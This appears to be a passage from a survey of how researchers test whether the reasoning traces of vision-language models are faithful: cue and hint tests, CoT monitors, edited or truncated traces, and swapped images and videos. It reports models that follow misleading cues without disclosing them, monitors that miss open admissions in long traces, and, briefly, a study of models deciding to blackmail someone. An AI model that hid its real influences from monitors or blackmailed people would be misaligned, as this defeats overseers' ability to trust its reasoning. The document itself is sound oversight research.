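A second model, the monitor, then reads each trace and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score for its performance comes from Guan and colleagues (2025), and *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the formula. Dividing the total effect by the rate of hinted answers gives R, the smallest share of those answers that the hint must have caused. In the example, R = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, or five of the six. The monitor's hit rate is the share of hinted answers that it flags, divided by R and capped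 at 1. The score is

hit rate × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁),

where TNR₀ and TNR₁ are the rates at which the monitor correctly raises no flag in runs without and with the hint. If it flags three of the six hinted answers and makes no false alarms, it scores 0.5 / 0.83 = 0.6. If it flags five, it scores 1, the maximum. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when R is 1. One that flags everything scores 0, since its true negative rates are 0.

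The hints shifted answers in all four models tested, though the debugging line had only a weak effect. The professor hint had more influence than the user hint. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues then compared two monitoring tasks. The hint monitor was given the hint and had to decide whether it had influenced the answer. The modality monitor, which was not told about any hint, had to decide whether the model had reasoned from the image.

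The modality monitor did better on the instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B. In one trace, the 7B model calculates an angle of 55°, notes that no option matches, and answers D (90°), the hinted answer. The hint monitor cleared the response because it found no mention of the bribe, but the modality monitor detected that the diagram didn't support the answer.

With the reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-VL-Thinking 8B and 32B, the hint monitor did better. In the example from the 32B model, the model derives a length of 2√3, which is option D, and confirms it by a second method. It then mentions that the professor chose C and answers C. The hint monitor detected this, but the modality monitor classified the response as grounded in the image because nearly all of the long trace is sound geometry.

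Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent traces can hide a model's reliance on text. In this example, though, the trace contains an open admission of that reliance, and the monitor misses it. The monitor's explanation also gives the final answer as D, when the model had answered C. The monitor should have failed this response, because its instructions were to mark down any response whose answer abandoned the observations from the image. The trace's length seems to have made the admission easy to overlook. A program that compared the conclusion of the geometry with the final letter would have found the problem without any information about the professor.

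A different monitor, InternVL3-38B, did worse on the modality task for every model, while GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor in a smaller check. Using a more capable monitor may not be enough. In practice, nobody gives the monitor a description of the cue, so the modality monitor is closer to real use. It did worse on the reasoning-trained models, whose traces people are most likely to monitor.

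A result from Sánchez Villegas and colleagues qualifies the finding that traces rarely name image cues. When they wrote the hints into the image, most were about as influential and as easy to detect as in the prompt. These models already had to read the whole problem from the image, so a sentence there was hardly a subtle visual feature. The low rates in the depth questions may depend more on how explicit a cue is than on whether it reaches the model as text or pixels.

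### Cues that real videos contain

Users rarely put a star beside the wrong option or claim to have bribed an examiner. A model might fail to mention these unusual cues but mention ordinary influences, or the reverse. Waterbirds and CelebA partly address this problem, and *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using captions like those that creators place over short videos.

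The benchmark has three versions of each video: one without the caption, one with an accurate caption, and one with a caption containing a single false fact. It has 5,063 such cases, some built on Video-MME. Eleven recent models averaged 90.1% without the caption, 98.5% with the accurate one and 51.9% with the false one. Of the answers that were right without a caption, 42.8% changed to the option the false caption supported, and only 0.6% changed to another wrong option. Accurate captions almost never produced those wrong answers, so the false claim was almost certainly responsible. The two Gemini models were less susceptible than the rest, but still followed the false caption on about a quarter of the questions they had got right.

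Zhu and colleagues examined 600 traces from three of the models. For each model, they took 100 traces in which the false caption had changed the answer and 100 in which the answer stayed correct. GPT-5.5 labelled the traces without being shown which group each came from.

| Model | Changed answers: caption cited as a reason | Changed answers: caption not mentioned | Correct answers: caption mentioned and rejected |
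|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 100 | 0 | 86 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 75 | 23 | 70 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 99 | 1 | 76 |

These rates are far higher than those for the image cues in the depth questions, which fits the idea that models mention explicit, respectable-looking influences. A keyword search is a poor test here because most traces mention the caption whether or not the model followed it. The traces differ in how the model uses the caption in its reasoning.

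Models sometimes mentioned the caption in their reasoning and still changed their answers. Of the 300 traces with changed answers, 138 noted that the caption conflicted with something else in the video, and 119 of those explained the conflict away. When a caption gave an alarm time of 07:04 and the phone on screen showed 07:05, Qwen3.5-Plus reasoned that the alarm had been set for 07:04 and was still ringing a minute later. A reader of that trace learns about the caption but also sees a plausible reason to trust it.

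### Reasoning that the tester cannot see

Seed 2.1 Pro, a model from ByteDance, failed to mention the caption in 23 traces, compared with at most one for each of the other two models. But Zhu and colleagues could label only a summary of its reasoning, and the full reasoning may have mentioned the caption every time. OpenAI likewise supplied only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning on the depth questions, and Balasubramanian and colleagues had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning in the visible reply.

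Whether a model appears to acknowledge a hint can depend on whether one checks its reasoning or its final reply. Young searched both for words related to the hint in the 12 open-weight models. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

Low rates for closed models are therefore hard to interpret. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three of them on text-only medical questions. Claude's responses mentioned a misleading hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. If a company withholds the reasoning, such a figure measures how often the text shown to the user mentions the hint. That matters to the user, but it shouldn't be ranked alongside articulation rates measured on full traces.

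### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so the chain of thought may be incomplete without being false.

To test this, they sampled up to 128 responses per question from small text models and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces giving the hinted answer would also mention the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, the probability for Gemma-3-4B rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 traces. The other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference for hints in the form of metadata or black squares beside the answer, so chance in sampling explains only some of the omissions.

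They also showed that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They took a trace that was written with the professor hint but never mentioned the professor, and gave it to the model along with the question, this time without the hint. This made the hinted answer more probable. The hint had evidently shaped the argument in the trace, which then helped produce the answer.

This is a good reason not to treat an articulation rate as a measure of faithfulness as a whole, but it is a weaker defence of using traces to discover influences. A reader normally sees one trace, not 16, and can't tell from it when a hint has changed the argument without being mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava describe the test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and it works for that purpose.

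The judge in their experiment agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When most traces don't mention the cue, a judge can agree with people most of the time and still be nearly useless at finding the ones that do. A tester should hand-label enough traces that name the cue to check both how many of the judge's reported mentions are real and how many real mentions it finds.

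### Naming one cue and omitting another

A reasoning trace may mention one cue but omit another. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B scenes of coloured polygons and asked for the colour of one of them. They used marks in the image to suggest a wrong colour, and in some cases added a second cue, a sentence in the prompt suggesting the same colour.

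On 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues, the image marks alone led it to the wrong answer they pointed to 44 times, and 40 of those traces mentioned no cue. With the sentence added, errors rose to 49, but only 6 of those traces mentioned no cue. Counting only the errors with no cue mentioned would make the model look better, although it was now wrong on nearly every scene. The frequency of these errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors whose traces mention no cue, so a tester has to report both the rate and the share.

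The model made 49 errors with both cues present. In 35 of them the trace named only the sentence, in 3 only the marks, in 5 both, and in 6 neither. The disclosure rate is therefore 43 of 49 if any mention counts, but 5 of 49 if the trace must name both cues. It isn't clear how much the marks contributed when the sentence was also present, but on their own they had misled the model on most of these scenes. The labels are fairly reliable. When people checked a sample, the judge matched their final labels on 54 of 55 judgments about image cues and all 58 about text cues. The judge only had to decide whether a trace mentioned a cue, which is easier than deciding whether the trace relied on it.

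Asking for disclosure did not reliably help. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 matched polygon scenes fell from 6 to 0, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer in 39 of them. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, the same instruction raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

In small runs, two newer closed models differed sharply in whether they mentioned the misleading cues they followed. On 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, gpt-6-luna followed the cues 19 times and never mentioned them. On 42 polygon scenes, gemini-3.5-flash-lite followed them 20 times and mentioned at least one cue every time. The tasks differ and the samples are small, so these runs don't rank the two models, but they show that silent cue-following still occurs in models from late 2026.

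## Editing or cutting the reasoning and watching the answer

This experiment changes the model's reasoning trace while keeping the question and video the same, whereas a cue test changes the question and lets the model write the trace freely. If the answer depends on the trace, at least some of these changes should alter the answer.

### Four edits on a text model

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four edits to the reasoning of a text-only model with 175 billion parameters. The edits would look like this for the kitchen clip.

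| Edit | What the tester does to the trace | Suspicion it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Keeps only the step about the kettle, then asks for the answer | The model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning |
| Adding a mistake | Changes "carton" to "towel" in one step and lets the model continue from there | The model ignores what it has written |
| Filler | Replaces the whole trace with dots | The extra tokens help, whatever they contain |
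| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the early steps, then lets the first model continue | The wording carries information that a reader can't see |

They sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. For the first two edits, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or the mistake, and measured the area above the curve. This area is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over all positions.

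| Test | Area, trace cut | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
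| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model relied on its traces for algebra but hardly at all for school science. A model can also rely on a trace without gaining much accuracy from it. On LogiQA, cutting the trace changed many answers, but the full trace raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

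One example shows how little a changed answer can reveal about the model's logic. The correct answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. With 24 changed to 20 in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

The model was no more accurate with dots in place of the trace than with no trace at all, and paraphrasing the trace left accuracy about the same. These results are evidence against this model using the extra tokens for hidden computation or hiding a code in the trace's wording. More recently, Zaman and Srivastava replace the trace with a single "..." to test whether the answer depends on it, and count the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

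Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Their explanation is that a model gains little from a reasoning trace when it can already answer the question.

### Harder questions, heavier reliance

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the effect of difficulty more closely, also on text models. They took questions the model had answered correctly, altered one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They didn't ask for the answer in a new message, because the model could then solve the question afresh.

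With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics (ordinary accuracy 86.5%), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks (57.9%). The type of edit mattered much less than the task. Jia and Mu put false numbers into hard multi-step arithmetic, which led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases. A repeat of this test should also let the model continue from unaltered steps, since a model that is often wrong will lose some of its right answers by chance.

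When a model answers correctly after a reasoning step is altered, it may have ignored the mistake, or it may have corrected it in writing, in which case the answer may still depend on the trace. Jia and Mu used a language model as a judge to separate these cases, but the share it labelled as silently ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions. The share of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions, so it is the safer number to report.

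### Suppressing the reasoning of multimodal models

Zhao and colleagues applied these edits to image tasks, using the five open models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To suppress the reasoning, they filled the reasoning section with two short sentences saying that the final answer came next. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points, and its last column shows the entropy of the answer on CV-Bench before and after.

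| Model | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench | Spatial-MM, objects | Spatial-MM, multi-hop | WhatsUp | Entropy, CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | −1.40 | −1.28 | −0.13 | +6.15 | −0.09 | 10.86 → 11.51 |
| Video-R1 | +0.28 | +0.32 | −0.51 | −0.97 | −0.71 | 0.15 → 4.13 |
| Vision-R1 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −2.25 | 0.00 | +0.19 | 0.0003 → 0.04 |
| VLAA-Thinker | −1.18 | +0.49 | −0.26 | +1.30 | +0.57 | 0.02 → 1.14 |
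| ViGoRL-Spatial | +1.28 | +1.52 | +0.97 | +5.18 | +2.28 | 0.29 → 0.62 |

Twenty of the 25 changes are smaller than 1.5 points. Zhao and colleagues write that Video-R1 and Vision-R1 changed most, but in their results the largest changes are those of SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial on the multi-hop questions. These questions seem to need reasoning most, yet both models scored higher without writing it out. Their scores rose to 60.5% and 61.2%, about the same as the 61.2% of the model they were trained from.

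The percentages are consistent with a test of 309 questions, so SpaceR's gain is a net 19 questions. This gain is significant by McNemar's test if no more than 93 questions changed between right and wrong. Answers may also have changed where accuracy moved little, because wrong answers that became right offset right answers that became wrong.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If token i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

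H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when the model is certain. It rose for every model on all four benchmarks for which Zhao and colleagues report it, even where accuracy improved.

These figures are hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues computed them over the model's whole vocabulary. Four equally likely letters have an entropy of only 1.39 nats (2 bits), so much of Video-R1's 4.13 must come from tokens other than the answer letters. SpaceR's entropy was nearly 11 even with ordinary prompts, although it answered 78% of the CV-Bench questions correctly. A second measurement, restricted to the valid letters, is easier to interpret. Entropy was again highest when reasoning was suppressed, but the probability of the correct letter stayed close to its usual level.

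A trace may therefore raise a model's confidence without improving its accuracy. This is unsurprising if the trace ends by naming an option, since the model then only has to copy the letter.

### Starting the trace with a false statement

In the wrong-thought test, Zhao and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a statement supporting a randomly chosen wrong option and let the model continue. In the wrong-caption test, they put a misleading description of the image before the question. Each test also had a version with a correction, in which the false thought ended with "but I think" and the false caption ended with a remark that it might be wrong.

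False thoughts and false captions both lowered accuracy substantially, and the corrections recovered part of the loss. For VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, a wrong thought pushed the probability of the correct letter close to zero, and the added "but" restored much of it, so the models evidently still had the information needed to answer. True thoughts and captions raised accuracy, and the same expressions of doubt lowered it. The models' answers depended on what the text asserted and how firmly, and too little on whether it matched the image.

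Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure" to test whether the models were merely confused and had no way to express it. After a wrong thought, the five models chose that option only 0.7% to 8.4% of the time on average, and adding it did not generally improve accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues ran a larger version of the wrong-thought test, with better controls, on ten open reasoning-trained models. They inserted one sentence at the start of the reasoning, which was false ("The walls of the bathroom are blue"), true, or a neutral statement about looking carefully at the image. They analysed only questions that the model had answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and after the true one.

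| | After the neutral sentence | After the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 94.3% correct | 49.8% correct |
| Charts | 96.0% correct | 69.1% correct |
| Mathematics shown as an image | 93.6% correct | 77.6% correct |

Inserting a neutral sentence did little harm, so the false content caused most of the errors. Results on the photographs ranged from 84.0% correct for Gemma-4-26B to 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Wording the false sentence as an observation ("Looking at the image, ...") made nearly every model more likely to accept it. When given a written description instead of the photograph, the models recovered in 86% of cases on average, so they can check their own statements but do so far less often against an image. Lyu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhihao Zhu and others in which video models corrected fewer than 10% of the reasoning errors inserted into their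 traces.

Zhao and colleagues found four closed models from OpenAI and Google less vulnerable than the open ones, though not immune. One closed model called a cooler a "bucket" to make the image fit a false caption. The wrong-thought comparison isn't quite fair, because outsiders can't write into a closed model's reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues had to tell these models in the prompt to start from the wrong thought. Lyu and colleagues found that moving a false sentence from the reasoning to the prompt can greatly raise or lower a model's recovery rate. On photographs, the rate rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B and fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B.

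### Models that resist a wrong thought and contradict themselves

If the kitchen trace opens with the false statement that the woman picks up a towel, the model can continue from that statement and answer D, the towel. It can also correct the error by writing that the object is a milk carton, and answer B. Or it can keep writing about the towel and still answer B.

The last response gives the correct answer, but that answer contradicts its trace. A tester who looks only at accuracy would call the model robust. Many of the correct answers in the wrong-thought test also contradicted their traces, which fits the earlier finding that the most robust open models were also the least consistent.

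This is awkward for anyone who wants a model to be both accurate and readable, but it follows from how the test works. If a model's answer depends on its trace, corrupting the trace will make the answer wrong unless the model corrects the error in writing. Corruption has little effect when the answer depends little on the trace, but such a trace is also less useful to a reader.

Zhao and colleagues' confidence figures support this account. They tested whether the probability a model gives the correct letter under an ordinary prompt predicts whether its answer will stay correct when it is given a wrong thought. The prediction was very good for SpaceR, with an AUC of 0.945 (0.5 is chance). When SpaceR already strongly favoured the right answer, the false text rarely changed it. The AUC was only 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker and 0.637 for Vision-R1, and these models more often followed the false text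 to a wrong answer consistent with it. Prior confidence was also little help in Lyu and colleagues' test. On photographs that a model had answered with over 99% confidence, it recovered only 47.5% of the time on average.

Lyu and colleagues counted how often the final answer departs from a conclusion stated in the reasoning. In 2,914 traces, the reasoning explicitly settled on the false answer, and in 742 of these (25%) the model then gave the right one. The reverse happened in only 22 traces. In some of the 742, the model inspected the image again after the reasoning had ended, so a tester should also look for a correction there before calling the response contradictory. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) presents a method meant to exploit the model's ability to depart from its stated reasoning. The method leaves a misleading trace unchanged and, at the final answer, shifts the model's attention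 from the text towards selected parts of the image.

The closed models resisted wrong thoughts fairly well and were also more consistent, sometimes because they corrected themselves in writing. Papers that report accuracy on a wrong-thought test should therefore also report the share of right answers that follow a written correction.

### Following the answer step by step

The tests so far change the text of a trace. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues left the text unchanged and tracked the model's answer as the trace progressed. They tested 18 instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models from the Qwen and InternVL families on science and mathematics questions with images. After each step of a trace, they added "Answer:" and recorded the probability of every option.

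The resulting confidence curves separated early. The probability of the correct option rose over the trace when the final answer was right and fell when it was wrong. In the wrong cases, the probability of the option the model eventually chose stayed high or rose further. Curves grouped by final outcome must differ by the end, but their early separation is the basis for the finding, mentioned earlier, that later steps mostly reinforce an early choice.

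They also recorded the step at which each model settled on its final answer. With no limit on the number of steps, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct took 1.3 steps on average when it was right. The median was 0, so it had settled on at least half of these answers before writing anything. The reasoning-trained version took 4.8 steps on average, with a median of 6. InternVL3.5-8B had a median of 0 even in its thinking mode.

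Truncation curves apply early answering to images by showing accuracy at each point where the trace is cut. On MathVerse, the accuracy of the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models rose steadily with the amount of trace kept, while that of the instruction-tuned models changed little. On ScienceQA, where accuracy was high from the start, the curves were mostly flat. This matches the text results, in which traces mattered more on harder questions.

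Goodfire's *Reasoning theater* uses the term "performativity" for cases where a model has already settled on an answer but its text still reads as deliberation. To measure it, the paper compares three ways of predicting the final answer from a given point in the trace: forcing the model to answer early, probing its internal activations, and having a reader judge from the text. Performativity is high when either of the first two predicts the final answer much better than the reader does.

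### Net gain is not a gain in accuracy

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues summarise the effect of a trace as net gain. This is the share of initially wrong answers that the reasoning repairs, minus the share of initially right answers that it breaks:

net gain = repaired / initially wrong − broken / initially right.

Suppose a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, and its reasoning then makes 12 of those wrong and corrects 10 of the other 40. The net gain is 10/40 − 12/60 = 0.25 − 0.20 = +0.05, but accuracy falls from 60% to 58%. This happens because the formula gives the two shares equal weight, although they come from groups of different sizes. Accuracy rises only if the reasoning corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

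Net gain can also be positive when the reasoning contributes nothing. If reasoning only made the model guess again, with the same 60% chance of being right on every question, it would repair 60% of the wrong answers and break 40% of the right ones. The net gain would be +0.20, but accuracy would stay at 60%.

The published counts for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B show how much the measures can differ. Each row covers 436 MathVerse problems. The text-dominant version of a problem gives the full problem as text beside the diagram, and the vision-only version puts everything in the image.

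| Model and version | Right before reasoning | Repaired | Broken | Right after reasoning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, text-dominant | 272 | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 338 | +0.48 |
| Instruct, vision-only | 153 | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 252 | +0.21 |
| Thinking, text-dominant | 127 | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 307 | +0.56 |
| Thinking, vision-only | 108 | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 254 | +0.35 |

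For the Instruct model, moving the problem into the image cuts the net gain by more than half but raises the improvement in accuracy from 15 to 23 points. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues write that instruction-tuned models gain more as problems depend more on the image. For this model, that is true of accuracy but not of net gain.

The Thinking model has the largest net gain, but its starting accuracy is suspiciously low. Before reasoning, it gets only 29% of the text-dominant problems right, against 62% for the Instruct model and 25% for guessing. It was trained to reason before answering, so the low score may simply reflect an unfamiliar demand to answer immediately. In that case, part of the apparent benefit of reasoning is recovery from a handicap that the test imposed. The four underlying counts are more useful than any single score, and a tester should compare the starting accuracy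 with that of an ordinary direct-answering prompt.

### Altering words and zoomed-in images separately

Liu and colleagues separately altered the text and the crops in traces from DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, the two zooming systems mentioned earlier. They had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text, and they moved and resized the crop frame so that it barely overlapped the original region. The benchmark questions are about small details in large images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

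| System | Benchmark | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

Every change in the text column is statistically significant, and none in the crop column is. Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning.

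That conclusion is a little too strong, because a crop can affect the answer through the text that follows it. If the model zooms in on a cup, writes that the cup is red and then answers "red", the crop may have determined the answer entirely. Replacing the crop afterwards while keeping the sentence about the red cup won't change the answer. The experiment measures only what the crops contribute beyond the text, which is close to zero. The model also has access to the full image throughout.

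Many of the original crops were also unhelpful. GPT-4o judged that they supported the answer in only 50.0% of DeepEyes's responses on V* Bench and 26.2% of Pixel-Reasoner's, and replacing one unhelpful crop with another should not make the answer worse. A good control keeps crop size constant, as *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) does by comparing the chosen region with random patches of the same size. To find out whether a crop shaped the reasoning, a tester would have to replace it as soon as it appears and let the model regenerate the rest of the trace.

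### Edits that the model would not have written

One objection to these experiments is that the altered traces are unnatural. A model may ignore or correct a clumsy insertion, even though it would have relied on a sentence it wrote itself.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give good evidence for this from text models in *Thought Branches*. In scenarios where a model sometimes decides to blackmail someone, they added sentences to the trace that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had little effect on the decision. They then let the model continue its own trace many times and chose continuations that expressed the same idea. These continuations had a much larger effect, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

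They also found that deleting a sentence may not remove its content, because the model can write the same idea again a few lines later. When a hint had shaped a trace without appearing in it, the bias towards the hinted answer usually built up gradually over many sentences, so changing any one of them might have little effect even though the trace as a whole mattered.

For these reasons, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model ignores its trace. These problems matter less for the wrong-thought results, where unnatural sentences changed about half the answers on photographs and a neutral sentence in the same place changed few. Jia and Mu add that models increasingly have to continue from text they didn't write, such as the output of a tool or another model, so the artificial case is becoming more common.

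Resampling also works for multimodal models. In the kitchen example, the tester would keep the first two steps, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the answers after continuations that mention a towel with the answers after those that don't. Every continuation starts from the same video and first two steps, so only chance decides which ones mention the towel at that point. The method requires random sampling, and the model has to make the mistake often enough to be counted.

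### When trace and answer share a hidden cause

A trace and an answer may also agree because they have a common cause, in which case Bao and colleagues would call the trace an explanation rather than reasoning. Editing the trace is the right way to detect this, because the answer should then stay the same.

However, editing a trace shows how it can affect the answer, which may differ from the original trace's effect. If a false step about a towel changes the answer from B to D, the text can override the model's other information. But the model might still have answered B with no trace, so it is worth both editing and removing the trace on the same questions. If the answer stays the same without the trace but changes after a false statement, the model didn't need the original reasoning, even though false reasoning could mislead it.

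A trace that had no influence on the answer may still accurately describe the computation behind it, as may steps written after the answer. An influential trace could also misdescribe that computation. In a post about their work, Cox and colleagues credit the blogger nostalgebraist with the point that a causal path from question to trace to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. Jia and Mu accordingly claim to measure only how much the answer depends on the text.

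That dependence may change with training. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that reasoning-trained text models depend causally on their traces more than ordinary language models do, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers strengthens the dependence. The open multimodal models that Zhao and colleagues tested had also gone through reinforcement learning, yet several kept the right answer while their reasoning supported a different one. The result from text models therefore may not hold for multimodal models, even those trained in a similar way.

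## Changing the image or video and checking what the reasoning says about it

Editing a reasoning trace shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the model based the trace on the video. A model could write nearly the same steps about "a person in the early frames" for any clip and still base its answer on them. Testers check for this by changing the visual input and seeing whether the trace changes, or by comparing each visual statement in the trace with the unaltered input.

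### The same question with a different video

Fan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL for stock reasoning of this kind. They ran the reasoning-first prompt twice on each question, once with the question's own Video-MME video and once with a random video from the same task type, of similar length where possible. They tested the 32B model on 120 questions and the 7B model on 180. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain differences between the two traces.

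They compared the traces by word overlap, using the Jaccard index. If A and B are the sets of different words in the two traces, the index is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of words found in both traces divided by the number found in at least one. They first removed the final answer line, common words such as "the", and words such as "video" and "frame" that almost any trace would contain.

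Suppose the kitchen trace reads "The woman sets the kettle on the table, opens the fridge and takes out a milk carton", and the trace for another video reads "A man opens the boot of a car and takes out a wheel". Without common words such as "the" and "on", the first trace has nine words and the second has six. They share "opens" and "takes", which leaves 13 different words in total, so J = 2/13 ≈ 0.15.

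The average overlap was close to that, at 0.14 for the 32B model and 0.12 for the 7B model. The answer letter changed in 67.2% and 59.9% of the pairs, respectively. Stock reasoning would have produced an overlap near 1 and few changed answers, so the experiment rules it out for these models on this benchmark.

In one example, the question is what two Spider-Men are doing, and the right answer is C, drinking tea. With the correct video, the 32B model describes a teapot and cups and answers C. When the video is replaced with one of a baseball game, the model writes that the clip shows no Spider-Men and that none of the options apply. The overlap is 0.13.

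This refusal also shows a weakness in the 67.2% figure. The scoring program behind it falls back on the last option letter in the response, so it would count the refusal as a change from C to D. A stricter program, which accepts only a clearly marked answer, found no letter in 63 of the 32B model's 120 responses to swapped videos. Under the stricter program, the model kept its letter in 18 pairs and changed it in 31. In the other 71, at least one response had no letter. Fan and colleagues describe the missing letters as refusals, but some may be formatting failures, since about 13% of the model's ordinary reasoning responses also lacked a clearly marked letter.

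The 7B model, by contrast, usually picked an option even when the swapped video had nothing to do with the question. Only 18 of its 180 responses to swapped videos lacked a letter. It kept the same letter in 65 pairs and changed it in 95. Keeping the same letter doesn't prove that the model ignored the video, because it could answer some of these questions from the text alone.

### Taking visual information away in steps

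Fan and colleagues also degraded the video in stages, on 96 questions for the 32B model and 144 for the 7B model. They first shuffled the 16 frames, then repeated the middle frame 16 times, then used only black frames. The table also includes two kinds of swapped video. Changes and overlaps are relative to the response to the real frames.

| Frames shown | 32B: accuracy | Answers changed | Word overlap | 7B: accuracy | Answers changed | Word overlap |
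|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 58.3% | – | 1.00 | 60.4% | – | 1.00 |
| Shuffled | 57.3% | 37.5% | 0.36 | 58.3% | 26.4% | 0.32 |
| One frame repeated | 45.8% | 54.2% | 0.24 | 43.1% | 52.8% | 0.16 |
| Black | 40.6% | 60.4% | 0.24 | 36.8% | 61.8% | 0.15 |
| Other video, same task type | 20.8% | 76.0% | 0.14 | 29.2% | 65.3% | 0.13 |
| Other video, different subject area | 24.0% | 72.9% | 0.13 | 29.2% | 61.1% | 0.11 |

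Accuracy falls at every step from real to black frames in both models, but with only four steps, this trend is not significant after correction for multiple tests. Frame order hardly affects the score, but using only one frame lowers it by 12 to 17 points. With black frames, both models score about the same as they do on the same questions with no video (38.5% and 40.3%). The figures for the swapped videos are even lower, but they aren't accuracies in the usual sense because the new video may not support the original answer.

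The shuffled row is a better baseline for the swap than an overlap of 1, because even under greedy decoding a small change in the input can change the model's output. Reordering the frames cut the 32B model's word overlap to 0.36 and changed 36 of its 96 answers, yet the number of correct answers fell by only one. In both models, the share of answers that changed was about 39 percentage points higher after swapping the video than after shuffling its frames. This difference is a fairer estimate of how much the answers depend on the video's content than the swap result alone.

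Low word overlap between the two traces doesn't show that the second one accurately describes the second video. "Opens" and "opened" count as different words, so a paraphrase of the first trace looks like a new trace. An invented description of the second video would also have low overlap with the first trace. Anyone who repeats the swap should therefore check whether the second trace is true of the second video.

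### Whether the answer follows the image or the trace

Swapping the video before the model starts reasoning changes the input for both the trace and the answer. If the answer changes, the new trace may have caused it, or the trace and the answer may each depend on the video separately. The second explanation is plausible here because the traces responded to the video but did not improve accuracy.

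Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, separated the two influences by changing the image after the model had written its reasoning. They built 800 pairs of nearly identical images, mostly of mathematics problems, in which a small detail changes the correct answer. After a model had reasoned about one image, they replaced that image with the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, and let it continue. They counted its answer as correct only if it fitted the new image.

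| Model | Accuracy without a swap | After the swap | After the swap, when the user asks for a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

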